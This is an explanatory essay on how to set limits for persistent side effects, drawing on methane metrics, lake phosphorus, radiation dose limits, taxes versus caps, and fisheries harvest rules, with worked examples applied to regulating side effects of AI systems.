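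CO2 equivalent = GWP100 × [0.75 × 100 × (E(t) − E(t−20))/20 + 0.25 × E(t)]

The first term spreads the one-off release over 20 years. The second accounts for the slow warming that continues after emissions have levelled off. Multiplying out gives a shorter form:

CO2 equivalent = GWP100 × [4 × E(t) − 3.75 × E(t−20)]

*Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) compares three sources that all emit one tonne of methane a year from now on but have different emission histories. The table shows each source's annual CO2 equivalent in tonnes.

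| Earlier emissions per year | GWP100 | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 tonne | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| none | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| 2 tonnes | 28 | −98 | 7 |

The standard conversion overstates the temperature effect of the long-established source in the first row by a factor of four and, during the first 20 years, understates that of the new source in the second row by a factor of four. _What the 'controversial' GWP* methane metric means for farming emissions_ (Dwyer, 2025) quotes similar ranges from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with the conversion too high by a factor of 3 to 4 for constant emissions and too low by a factor of 4 to 5 for new ones. Over a century, the two methods give the same total for a new source, since 20 years at 112 and 80 years at 7 add up to 2,800 tonnes, the same as 100 years at 28.

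Lynch and colleagues checked both conversions against the warming in their simulations. They multiplied the cumulative CO2 equivalents by the warming per tonne of CO2. The GWP* result followed the simulated temperature fairly closely, rising fast and then slowly, though it was somewhat too low. The GWP100 result was a straight line. When methane emissions were falling, it showed further warming while the simulated temperature fell.

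These tests compare the formula with a model, not with observations, and two of the four authors helped devise GWP*. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 also depend on the history of emissions, so they may need adjusting for other scenarios. Still, critics of GWP* mostly accept the physics. Joeri Rogelj, one of the most prominent, told Dwyer that the method works at any level and that "the debate is on the application".

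The formula also gives the rate of decline at which methane stops adding to warming. The CO2 equivalent is zero when 4 × E(t) equals 3.75 × E(t−20), that is, when emissions have fallen by 6.25% in 20 years, or about 0.3% a year. A faster decline lets the temperature drop.

Because methane's warming effect fades, the order in which people cut methane and CO2 emissions matters. Lynch and colleagues ran one simulation in which methane emissions stopped in year 50 and CO2 emissions in year 100, and another with the order reversed. Stopping methane first reduced warming sooner but left the world warmer in the long run, because CO2 had accumulated for another 50 years.

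Cael and Goodwin (2023), in *Global methane pledge versus carbon dioxide emission reduction*, found that it also matters whether a cut lasts. They compared a 30% cut in methane by 2030 with an equivalent CO2 cut, using a 20-year conversion. If emissions returned to their old path after 2030, the methane cut was ahead by 0.06°C in 2034, but the CO2 cut caught up by about 2057. If emissions stayed on the lower path, the methane cut was ahead by about 0.2°C in the 2050s and stayed ahead for more than a century. Temporarily reducing an effect that fades therefore gives a temporary benefit, while a permanent reduction lowers the steady state. Cutting one gas cannot replace cutting the other, and Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) argues that holding peak warming well below 2°C requires strict methane cuts as well as net-zero CO2.

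### Who benefits from a past baseline

The main objection to GWP* is that it favours those who already emit a lot. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, call this grandfathering, because GWP* judges each country against its own past emissions. In 2015, Australia had the third-highest methane emissions per person among the countries they compared, but it ranked lowest when they recalculated the figures using GWP*, with a negative total that it could in principle set against its CO2. Brazil and China moved up to second and third place because their emissions had grown.

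The Clean Air Task Force's *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics* gives the example of two countries that each emitted a million tonnes of methane from cattle in 2020. The first had emitted that much every year for decades, while the second had emitted half as much in 2000 and had since become less poor. In a later version of GWP*, the first country's methane counts as 8 million tonnes of CO2 and the second's as 68 million.

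Cain and colleagues reply that a metric measures warming, and that who should act is a separate question. They also observe that a rich country that cuts its CO2 emissions to zero can already call itself climate-neutral, although the warming from its past emissions remains and nobody requires it to remove them. Requiring farmers but not power companies to undo past warming needs its own justification. In The Irish Times' *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025), Allen likewise said that governments, not scientists, must decide whether farmers should undo past warming.

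That is a good answer to the charge that the metric is wrong, but it doesn't remove the worry about how governments will use it. In October 2025, according to Dwyer, New Zealand weakened its 2050 target for cutting methane from livestock and waste from 24–47% to 14–24%. Its Climate Change Commission had recommended 35–47%. The government did not adopt GWP*, but it followed the related principle of "no additional warming", under which a country need only keep its contribution to warming from growing. University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026) reports that 42 scientists and other academics warned in May 2026 that such approaches may be used to justify weaker cuts.

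*Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’* (Duffy, Doedens and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical problems, with Ireland as the example. First, a country's "no additional warming" target assumes that other countries make deep cuts. Each country that adopts such a target leaves more for the rest to do, which encourages them to adopt one too. Second, as methane in the air declines worldwide, each remaining tonne traps more heat, so a level of emissions that once kept Ireland's contribution stable stops doing so, as early as 2056 in the paper's simulation.

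Allen and the Clean Air Task Force, though on opposite sides of this dispute, both support separate targets for methane and CO2. With separate targets, nobody has to convert a stock that fades into an equivalent amount of one that is permanent.

The same dispute could arise over AI, although none of these papers discusses it. If a regulator charged companies only for increases in a fading side effect, an established company with a large, steady effect would pay almost nothing, while a newcomer would pay heavily to reach the same size. Yet the established company's effect would stay that large only because the company kept adding to it. A regulator can avoid this problem by measuring each company's additions from zero.

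### When the damage stays

In all these cases the temperature follows the emissions, but the condition of a shallow lake may not follow the cause of its damage.

In a clear shallow lake, plants cover the bottom, hold the mud in place and compete with algae for nutrients. Sewage and farm runoff bring in phosphorus, which feeds the algae. Above a certain phosphorus concentration, the algae block so much light that the plants die. Wind and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and the water turns murky.

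When people reduce the phosphorus entering a lake, two things delay its return to clear water. The first is that the mud has stored phosphorus for years and keeps releasing it. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen et al., 2005), a comparison of 35 lakes, reports that phosphorus in most of them took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new level. This is ordinary persistence, but the stock includes phosphorus in the mud as well as in the water. The second delay is hysteresis. Even after phosphorus falls to a level where the lake used to be clear, the murky water blocks the light that new plants need. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants returned only after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

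An effect can outlast the buildup that caused it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lake keeps 80% of its phosphorus from year to year, turns murky above 150 units, and clears only below 100. With inputs of 24 units a year, phosphorus settles at 120 and the water is clear. If inputs rise to 32, phosphorus climbs toward 160 and the lake turns murky. Returning to 24 brings phosphorus back to 120, but the lake stays murky. A permanent reduction would clear it only if inputs fell below 20. A temporary halt could also work. If people stopped all inputs for three years, phosphorus would fall from 160 to 82, the plants could return, and 24 units a year would be safe again. Lake managers sometimes trigger the return to clear water by removing fish that stir up the mud or eat the tiny animals that graze on algae.

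The persistence of phosphorus is 0.8 throughout this example, so tracking the phosphorus alone would not reveal the problem. Someone has to measure the lake itself, both while the stock rises and while it falls. For AI, the equivalent is to check the affected people or institutions as well as the effect. When a company withdraws an AI tutor from schools that have laid off teachers, the number of users drops to zero long before the schools recover. Where such a threshold is likely, a limit has to keep the stock below it at all times, because a single crossing can cause the damage.

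## Choosing the form of limit and calculating the number

Choosing a limit requires knowing both what the harm depends on and the persistence β. Two effects that fade equally fast can still need different limits if one does harm for as long as it lasts and the other does harm only when someone adds to it. The procedure below follows from the balance equation and from practice in pollution control and radiation protection, but its application to AI is an inference.

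### What the harm depends on

Harm often depends on the present stock, and the natural choice is then a stock limit on the net total, set at the tolerable level K. For example, if an AI agent has left wrong entries in a customer database, the customers harmed this month are those whose records are still wrong, however long ago the agent made the mistake. If the effect fades and the stock starts below K, a rate limit of (1−β)K also works, because the stock levels off at K when additions stay at that limit. If the harm has a threshold, as in the shallow lake, K has to be safely below it.

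Other harm depends on the recent rate of activity. When AI agents send a clinic more appointment requests in an hour than its staff can read, patients wait until the staff catch up. The requests may stay in the clinic's records for years, but the records do no harm, so a rate limit fits. It has to cover a short period, because a monthly limit would let a whole month's requests arrive in one morning.

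Harm can also depend on total exposure over time, as when someone breathes dust at work for years. One way to measure exposure is to add up each month's stock, which gives a total in unit-months. Each added unit contributes 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1−β), unit-months before it disappears. That is 2 unit-months when β is 0.5 and 20 when β is 0.95. If people can tolerate X unit-months in all, lifetime additions must stay within X(1−β). With X at 1,200, the equivalent of 100 units for a year, the lifetime allowance is 600 units when β is 0.5 and 60 when β is 0.95. Gross counting is correct here even though the effect fades, because the exposure a unit has already caused stays in the total.

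Finally, harm can depend on the speed of change, as when a town loses a thousand jobs in a month instead of over twenty years. A rate limit fits here too, but with a window about as long as people need to adapt. A cap on additions limits how fast the stock rises but not how fast it falls, which matters if people have come to rely on the effect. When β is 0.5 and the stock is 20, the stock falls by 10 units in the first month if the operator stops abruptly.

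| Harm depends on | If the effect fades | If the effect is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present stock | Stock limit of K, or rate limit of (1−β)K | Stock limit of K |
| Latest flow | Rate limit with a short window | Rate limit with a short window |
| Total exposure over time | Lifetime total of X(1−β) | Lifetime total and a deadline for removal |
| Speed of change | Rate limit with a window as long as people need to adapt | The same |

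Many effects belong in more than one row and need a separate limit for each. A permanent effect needs both a rate limit and a stock limit if its sudden arrival and its continued presence each do harm.

### Calculating the number

In this example, a group of AI instances adds a combined 10 units of some effect each month, starting from zero. Harm depends on the current stock, and people can tolerate 100 units. The table shows how the stock changes at three levels of persistence.

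| Persistence β | Level the stock approaches | Month in which it reaches or passes 100 | Highest constant monthly rate that keeps it within 100 forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | never | 50 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | none; it keeps rising | 10 | 0 |

At β = 0.5 the operator could run five times as many instances and stay within the limit. At β = 0.95 the current rate is twice what the limit allows, but nobody would notice in the first year because the stock is still only 92 after twelve months. It reaches 97 after thirteen months and passes 100 in month 14. At β = 1 the permitted constant rate is zero, but the operator can still add a total of 100 units at any pace.

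"Forever" is a strict requirement, and some projects have an end date. Summing the additions over T months gives the highest constant rate R that keeps the stock within K until then:

R = K(1−β)/(1−βᵀ)

For a project of twelve months, R is 50 at β = 0.5 and 10.9 at β = 0.95. At β = 1 the formula fails, and R is K/T, or 8.3. If there is a stock S(0) at the start, K − βᵀS(0) replaces K. The higher rate is safe only if the operator stops after twelve months. At β = 0.95, a project that continued at 10.9 a month would push the stock towards 218. An extension therefore needs a new calculation, which allows 5 a month if the stock is already at 100.

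An error of 10% in K changes the permitted rate by 10%, but mistaking a β of 0.97 for 0.9 more than triples it. If measurements place β between 0.9 and 0.97, the permitted rate is between 3 and 10. A regulator who chooses the midpoint, 6.5, could end up with a stock of 217. It is safer to calculate with the highest plausible β and set the rate at 3. If β later turns out to be 0.9, the stock will have levelled off at 30, and the regulator can raise the rate limit.

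### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to put only a rate limit on a lasting effect. A limit of 10 units a month is stricter than necessary at β = 0.5, but at β = 1 it allows 600 units in five years, six times the tolerable stock. In both cases every monthly report shows 10 units and full compliance, so someone who reads only those reports cannot tell the cases apart.

The opposite mistake is to put a lifetime total on an effect that fades. If the lifetime total is 100 units and β is 0.5, the operator has to stop after ten months, when the stock is only 20 units. A year later almost nothing is left, but the operator still cannot resume. At β = 0.95 both limits fail. Under the rate limit of 10 units a month, the stock rises toward 200. Under the lifetime total, the operator has to stop when the stock is 80 and still cannot resume a year later, when it has fallen to 43.

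An unnecessary halt is a safer mistake than letting a permanent stock build up. A regulator can lift the halt as soon as someone shows that the effect fades, but amending a rule does not remove a permanent stock.

Still, caution can cause harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told Fortune (2026) that nuclear workers who wear full protective gear and respirators to avoid a low dose of radiation move more slowly, and that the heat stress could hurt them more than the dose. Similarly, halting an AI system that reads medical scans would harm patients if nobody else had time to read them.

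### Radiation workers have two limits

Radiation protection combines a long-term total with a short-term maximum. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to the body. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a worker's dose should average no more than 20 mSv a year over defined five-year periods and should not exceed 50 mSv in any single year. *Application of Dose Limits*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, expresses the same rule as 100 mSv per five years and 50 mSv per year. Under this rule, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of two years and then nothing for three.

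The ICRP derived its long-term figure from a lifetime total. The Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit* distinguishes tissue damage, which appears only above a threshold dose, from cancer, which the ICRP assumes can follow from any dose. The ICRP compared several doses that a person might receive over a working life and judged about 1,000 mSv to be just tolerable. Spread over fifty years, that is 20 mSv a year. The ICRP then allowed up to 50 mSv in one year for flexibility.

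In the first table's terms, cancer risk depends on total exposure, and the ICRP approximates a lifetime cap with a rate limit over a five-year window. Separate limits for individual organs, such as 500 mSv a year for the skin, prevent tissue damage, as ICRPaedia explains. The 50 mSv maximum does not serve that purpose.

Let r be the most that anyone may add in one year and Q the most in n years. Both limits matter only if r < Q < n × r. Radiation workers may receive at most 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv in five, which meets the condition because 50 < 100 < 250. If the one-year limit were 20 mSv, nobody could exceed 100 mSv in five years, so the five-year limit would be redundant. If the one-year limit were 100 mSv or more, it would be redundant itself.

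A stock limit can be almost redundant when paired with a rate limit. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure*, a page from the US workplace safety agency, reprints 1975 guidance that combines an annual limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) with a lifetime limit of 5 rem for every year of age above 18. The lifetime limit therefore constrains only workers who have exceeded 5 rem in some year. The guidance provided for such years with a "retrospective" annual limit of 10 to 15 rem, so a worker who had received 5 rem in every earlier year would have to offset the excess with lower doses later.

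The US annual limit is still 5 rem (50 mSv). Five years at that level add up to 250 mSv, two and a half times the ICRP's five-year limit. Higley named the unchanged annual limit as one of her concerns about a reform that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026. The NRC describes its dose limits as unchanged, but the proposal would let workers exceed certain annual limits as long as their doses stay below multi-year limits.

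In its proposal, the NRC also questions the reason for counting a total. Adding up small doses makes sense if cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. The NRC believes that relying on this assumption can lead to overly conservative protection at low doses. If low doses did no harm, a worker's total over many years would matter less than the dose in any short period. Anyone who proposes a lifetime total for an AI side effect likewise has to establish whether small additions accumulate in the people or institutions they affect, or whether those people and institutions absorb them.

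When a monthly maximum and a stock limit apply together, the maximum restricts additions while the stock builds up, and the stock limit restricts them afterwards. In the worked example, β is 0.95, the tolerable stock is 100, and people can adapt to at most 15 new units a month. The fastest possible path is then 15 units a month for seven months, which brings the stock to about 90, followed by 14 units in the eighth month and 5 a month from then on.

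### Charging a price instead

A regulator can also charge for each unit of an effect. A company that is taxed on its emissions will cut them as long as cutting another tonne costs less than the tax. If the regulator knew those costs exactly, it could choose a tax that produced the same emissions as any given cap, but companies know their costs better than the regulator does. If cutting emissions turns out to be unexpectedly expensive, companies under a cap must still meet it and pay the higher cost, while companies under a tax emit more than the regulator planned.

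The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 which of these errors is worse for a pollutant that does not accumulate. Suppose C is how much more each further cut costs than the one before, and D is how much more harm each further unit of pollution does than the one before. The tax is better if C is larger than D. When D is small, every unit does about the same harm, so missing the target slightly matters little. When D is large, for example just below a dangerous threshold, the regulator needs to control the quantity.

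Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, and Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended this comparison to pollutants that accumulate. Under a tax, a surprise in one year's emissions remains in the stock. If emissions exceed the plan by u, the excess is still βu a year later and β²u the year after. Surprises are as likely to be low as high, so on average their direct effects cancel. What remains is the extra damage from variation, which in both models grows with the square of the deviation. The squares of the surviving amounts are u², β²u², β⁴u² and so on. If a discount factor d gives next year's damage slightly less weight than this year's, the total is u² times:

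1 + dβ² + d²β⁴ + … = 1/(1−dβ²)

The tax is therefore better if C is larger than D/(1−dβ²). This is Newell and Pizer's result for the simplest case, with no growth and cost surprises that are independent from year to year. Hoel and Karp's condition for annual decisions is the same except that it also multiplies D by d, because emissions in their model start doing damage a year later.

| Persistence β | How many times steeper than damage costs must be for the tax to win (d = 0.97) |
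| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 8 |
| 1 | 33 |

Faster decay favours a price over a cap because any excess disappears sooner. If a tax lets through 10 units too many in one year, almost none remain ten years later at β = 0.5, but about 6 remain at β = 0.95 and all 10 at β = 1. A cap prevents the excess, which matters more the longer the excess would last.

Yet both papers found that a tax was better for CO2, one of the most persistent pollutants, because a single year's emissions are small compared with what is already in the air. In Newell and Pizer's figures, the excess stock was 34 times the annual emissions, so a somewhat higher or lower total in one year hardly changed the damage per tonne. D was so small that multiplying it by 25, the factor for their assumptions, made little difference. D would have had to be about 7,300 times larger for a cap to match a tax that stayed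 in place for one year, and 360 times larger to match one that stayed in place for forty. Newell and Pizer estimated that the best cap would bring a net gain of $225 million in its first year, and the best tax $520 million more than the cap. Hoel and Karp concluded that only a change by a factor of more than 1,000 would reverse their ranking.

Both papers assume that atmospheric CO2 declines at a constant rate of less than 1% a year, although the real decline is uneven. The result does not depend on this simplification, since treating CO2 as permanent still gives Newell and Pizer a figure of about 4,400, down from 7,300.

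The small size of the annual flow relative to the stock is a much weaker argument for a price when the side effects come from AI. Newell and Pizer found that a price is generally preferable when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, but they made an exception for stocks smaller than twenty times the annual flow. Many side effects of AI are new, so the stock may be no larger than a few years' additions. In the worked example, the entire tolerable stock equals ten months of additions. Unexpected additions in a single year could use up much of the remaining room, so it would be a mistake to apply the case for a carbon tax to AI. Newell and Pizer also recommend a quantity limit when a dangerous threshold is close. If it is distant, they suggest a price at first and a cap later.

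Frequent adjustment favors a tax over a cap. In Hoel and Karp's CO2 example with annual decisions, a regulator who fixes all future taxes at the start should prefer a tax only if D/C is below 0.04. If the regulator can reset the tax each year after observing the stock, the threshold rises to 0.54. As decisions become more frequent, the tax always ends up better than the cap, but its advantage shrinks to zero. Operators can change what AI systems do within hours, so the choice between a tax and a cap might matter less for them than for power stations, provided that cost surprises are brief.

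### When cost surprises last

That proviso matters. Hoel and Karp assume that each period's cost surprise is independent of the last, such as a cold winter that raises demand for heating. Newell and Pizer let surprises carry over from one year to the next and find that this favours caps, because the resulting deviations in the stock add up instead of cancelling out.

Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, explain the difference with a fixed total of emissions that companies must spread over many periods. If cutting emissions is expensive only this year, companies should emit more now and make up for it later. Emissions then fluctuate while the cost of cutting the last tonne stays roughly constant, which is what a tax produces. If the increase in cost is permanent, waiting doesn't help, because cutting will be just as expensive next year. Companies should then keep emissions on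 the planned path and accept the higher cost, whereas a fixed tax would lead them to emit more than planned every year.

A cap can handle both cases if companies may save unused allowances for later years or borrow against future years' allowances. Unlike a strict monthly rate limit, a stock limit on a permanent effect already has this flexibility.

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) raises a more fundamental objection about the damage curve. If someone invents a cheaper way to cut emissions, the invention will still exist in ten years, so future emissions and the future stock will be lower. A tonne emitted today will therefore do less damage than the regulator expected. Companies under a tax respond to the lower cost by cutting a lot more, even though the benefit of cutting has also fallen, while companies under a cap don't change their emissions. The best response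 is to cut more, but not as much as companies do under the tax.

Which policy comes closer depends on φ, the fall in damage per tonne divided by the fall in the cost of cutting a tonne. If the invention lowers the cost by $10 and the damage by $3, φ is 0.3. Let M be the slope of the damage curve after adding up and discounting all future damage. Karp and Traeger's condition for preferring a tax is:

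M/C < 1 − 2φ

When φ is 0.3, the tax is better only if M is less than 40% of C. When φ is 0.5 or more, the cap is better even if the damage curve is flat. The flat case explains the factor of 2. The best response is then 1−φ times the response under a tax, which is closer to the cap's response of zero once φ exceeds one half.

φ is larger when companies adopt inventions slowly, since most of the effect on emissions then comes in later years. In Karp and Traeger's calculations for CO2, some plausible assumptions favoured a tax and others, equally plausible, favoured a cap. They do not dispute that the damage curve is nearly flat, only that its flatness settles the question.

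Their objection probably applies more strongly to AI than to most industries. When developers find a cheaper way to prevent a side effect, they can keep using it, so unexpected changes in cost will mostly last. Because of this and the small initial stocks, a cap is the better starting point for persistent AI side effects. A price suits effects that fade within a few periods and have no threshold nearby. None of these economists studied AI, and nobody has measured the slopes needed to apply their formulas to any of its side effects.

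A regulator may also have a ceiling that is not open to trade-offs, like the 100 units in the worked example. *Carbon Taxes* (Gordon, 2023) similarly argues that a quantity target gives better assurance of keeping warming below 2°C, because nobody knows exactly how emissions will respond to a given tax.

Newell and Pizer acknowledge that combining a price with a cap can do better than using either alone, although they knew of few if any real examples. The NRC's proposal comes close to being one. According to the American Institute of Physics, the normal limit for a worker would remain 5 rem a year. Below that level, licensees could decline to add protection by showing that it costs too much, and the proposal gives $5,200 for each rem avoided per person as an example of a reasonable threshold. This threshold puts a price on doses that the cap allows, though nobody would pay it as a tax. For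 an AI side effect with a β of 0.95, the equivalent would be a charge on every unit and a cap that holds additions to 5 a month once the stock reaches 100.

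## Adjusting the permitted rate to the state of the stock

Fisheries managers often recalculate their limits every year from an estimate of the fish population, rather than keeping a fixed number until somebody revises it. Because people value this stock and it regrows, the stock limit is a minimum population rather than a maximum, and the rate limit caps how much people take out each year rather than how much they add. AI systems can also deplete valuable things that renew themselves, such as the time of expert reviewers.

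### How much a stock can yield

In the simplest common model, logistic growth, a stock of size x gains this much in a year if nobody fishes:

growth = rx(1 − x/K)

- r is the yearly growth rate of a small stock with plenty of food and space.
- K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the habitat can support. (Earlier sections used K for the cap on a harmful stock.)

A small stock adds few fish because it has few parents, and a stock close to K adds few because crowding brings the term in brackets close to zero. Growth is largest at x = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch people can take every year without shrinking the stock.

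Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 tonnes. The maximum sustainable yield is then 100 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500 tonnes. Managers who want some margin might set the quota at 90 tonnes. Growth equals the quota at two stock sizes, about 342 and 658 tonnes. Between these sizes, growth exceeds the quota and the stock rises towards 658. Above 658, growth is less than the quota and the stock falls back towards 658. Below 342, growth is also less than the quota, but there the shrinking stock makes the next year's growth smaller still.

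If a bad year cuts the stock to 300 tonnes, it grows by 84 tonnes in the first year and the quota removes 90, a net loss of only 6. After five years the stock is still at 258 tonnes, a decline that a rough survey could easily miss, but after thirteen years it is below 10. If the quota were instead 20% of the stock, the first year's catch would be 60 tonnes and the stock would grow by 24. The stock would recover towards 500 tonnes, where a 20% catch equals the maximum yield, and the catch would pass 90 tonnes again in the tenth year.

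A quota of the full 100 tonnes leaves no margin, because growth matches it only at a stock of exactly 500, and any shortfall starts the decline. In a review of research on catch rules, Deroba (2009) reports that managers once aimed for the maximum sustainable yield but now mostly treat it as an upper limit. In the 1990s, New Zealand set fixed quotas at two-thirds of the maximum sustainable yield for developed fisheries that had a suitable population model. In the example, that quota would be 67 tonnes, and the decline would start only if the stock fell below 211.

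### Quotas, fractions and floors

A fixed quota allows the same catch every year, and a fixed fraction allows the same share of the stock. A third kind of rule sets a minimum stock and allows people to catch everything above it. Many fisheries use something in between, such as the "40-10" rule for bottom-dwelling fish on the US west coast. Under this rule, the permitted catch starts to shrink when the spawning stock falls below 40% of its unfished level and reaches zero at 10%.

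The table applies these rules to the example, with all amounts in tonnes. The 40-10 rule permits taking 20% of the stock when the stock is 400 tonnes or more.

| Stock | Yearly growth | Quota of 90 | 20% of the stock | Floor of 500 | 40-10 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 84 | 90 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 500 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 300 | 84 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 53 |
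| 200 | 64 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 27 |
| 100 | 36 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed quota of 90 tonnes takes 13% of a stock of 700 tonnes but 90% of a stock of 100 tonnes. According to Deroba, this is probably why fixed quotas leave fewer fish and cause more collapses than other rules with the same or a higher average catch.

If managers know the stock's size exactly, a floor usually produces the largest total catch, followed by gradual rules like 40-10, then fixed fractions, then fixed quotas. For fish that spawn only once, such as Pacific salmon, one study that Deroba cites found a floor yielded 24–57% more than a fixed fraction. In another, a fixed fraction yielded at least 29% more than a fixed quota.

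The larger catch varies more from year to year. With a floor of 500 tonnes and a stock of 300 tonnes, fishing would stop for three years. Taking a fixed fraction of the stock avoids closures, but the catch still rises and falls with the stock. In a simulation of a Hawaiian lobster fishery, the catch changed by an average of 156% from year to year under a fixed fraction and 43% under a fixed quota. The catch under the quota varied only because the fishery sometimes had to close.

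A floor does not always yield more than taking a fixed fraction of the stock. If the number of young fish hardly depends on the number of parents, protecting the parents does little to raise the catch. One study that assumed this found that a floor raised the average catch by 2% and the catch's relative variation by 49%. A fixed fraction can outperform a floor where good and bad conditions for young fish each last several years.

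Errors in estimating the stock also complicate the comparison. If the floor is 500 tonnes and managers estimate 550 when there are 480, they allow a catch of 50 when they should close the fishery. A floor still did better than a fixed fraction in most studies where managers ignored such errors when choosing the numbers in their rule, but fixed fractions and gradual rules tended to do better in studies where managers allowed for errors from the start. One compromise is to take only part of the surplus above the floor, which leads to fewer closures and, when the errors are large, a larger total catch. Deroba cautions that studies of particular fisheries cannot prove that one rule is best over a wide range of conditions.

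Fishing somewhat below the rate that gives the maximum catch reduces the catch only slightly. If people catch 15% of the example stock each year instead of 20%, it settles at 625 tonnes and yields 94 tonnes a year. The catch is 6% smaller, and 25% more fish remain in the sea. Deroba reports the same pattern in real fisheries, where yield changes little over a broad range of fishing rates.

### A working harvest control rule

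A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of the stock into a permitted catch. *Operational Harvest Control Rules and their Application to a Recovering Forage Fish* (Zahner, 2023) describes the rule for Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the stock is below a limit of 19,958 tonnes, nobody may fish. Above a trigger of 38,875 tonnes, people may take up to 20% of the stock. Between the two, the permitted fraction rises in a straight line.

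If that line starts from zero, the rule allows a catch of 7,775 tonnes at the trigger. At a stock of 30,000 tonnes, it allows 10.6% of the stock, or about 3,200 tonnes. A 23% fall in the stock therefore cuts the catch by 59%, whereas a fixed fraction would cut it by 23%.

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the herring stock fell from over 80,000 tonnes to under 20,000 by 1994, although scientists still disagree about the cause. The fishery reopened briefly in 1997 and 1998, but since 1999 the recommendation under the rule has been no directed fishing. The herring have not recovered, and the closure has cost nearby communities more than $250 million. One leading hypothesis is that a viral disease caused the crash and has kept the population low since. A harvest rule controls only what people take, so it cannot restore a stock that something else is keeping low.

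The stock has risen above the limit several times, but the rule then permits fishing rather than requiring it, and Alaska's managers chose to keep the fishery closed. Zahner simulated ten rules over the next thirty years. The existing rule managed the stock adequately, and so did one that allows fishing at a smaller stock.

### Potential biological removal

US law applies a similar idea to whales, seals and other marine mammals. Here the aim is to limit the deaths that people cause, for example when animals get tangled in fishing gear. These deaths are side effects in the strict sense, which makes the rule a closer model for AI than a fish quota. Taylor, Scott and colleagues explain that since 1994 the Marine Mammal Protection Act has required people to keep such deaths below the "potential biological removal" (PBR) of each population:

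PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

- Nmin is a minimum estimate of the number of animals.
- Rmax is the fastest yearly rate at which the population can grow.
- Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, with a default of 0.1 for endangered species.

Suppose a population has at least 10,000 animals and can grow by at most 4% a year. Half of that rate, applied to 10,000 animals, is 200 a year. Multiplying this by a recovery factor of 0.5 gives a limit of 100 human-caused deaths a year, while a factor of 0.1 gives a limit of 20.

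The formula halves Rmax because, in the logistic model, removing a fraction r/2 of the stock each year brings it to K/2, where growth is largest. In the fish example, r is 0.4, so r/2 gives the 20% rule. Multiplying r/2 by Fr lets the population settle at a higher level, K(1 − Fr/2), which is 75% of carrying capacity when Fr is 0.5 and 95% when Fr is 0.1.

Because Nmin is a low estimate, an uncertain count usually leads to a smaller allowance, so anyone who wants a larger one has a reason to pay for a better survey. *Frequent Questions*, from NOAA Fisheries, the US agency that runs the system, puts the probability of meeting the Act's goals at 95%. *Application for potential biological removal methods to seabird populations* uses the formula for birds, usually with a recovery factor between 0.1 and 0.5.

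NOAA Fisheries counts only net removals from the population against the limit. If rescuers free a badly entangled whale and it is no longer seriously injured, the incident does not count. Old surveys are harder to deal with, and the revised guidelines (NOAA Fisheries, 2023) address, among other topics, how to calculate Nmin in the years after a survey and how to correct it for bias.

### The collapse of the northern cod

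People fished northern cod, the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, for about five centuries before the stock collapsed. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign ships, and fell through the 1970s. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles. To let the stock rebuild, managers began to set quotas at a moderate target rate of fishing, which was in effect a fixed-fraction rule.

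The rule required an estimate of the stock, and the estimates were far too high. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, explain what went wrong at the fisheries department where they worked. In 1987, scientists there put the cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. A later assessment found that the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of the earlier estimate. There were several causes:

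- The amount of cod that commercial boats caught for a given effort more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Scientists took this as a sign of more fish, but part of the increase came from a more efficient fleet.
- Research surveys consistently showed a smaller stock than the commercial data. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two, without a good reason for that weighting.
- The 1986 survey found unusually many cod. Scientists already doubted the low counts of 1984 and 1985, because the water had been unusually cold, so they believed the high one. It turned out to be an outlier.

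An overestimate of that size turns an intended catch of 20% into 33%. In the logistic example, the stock would settle at 167 tonnes instead of 500 and yield 56 tonnes a year instead of 100. If the estimate were twice the true stock, people would take 40% a year, which equals the stock's maximum growth rate, and the stock would decline towards zero.

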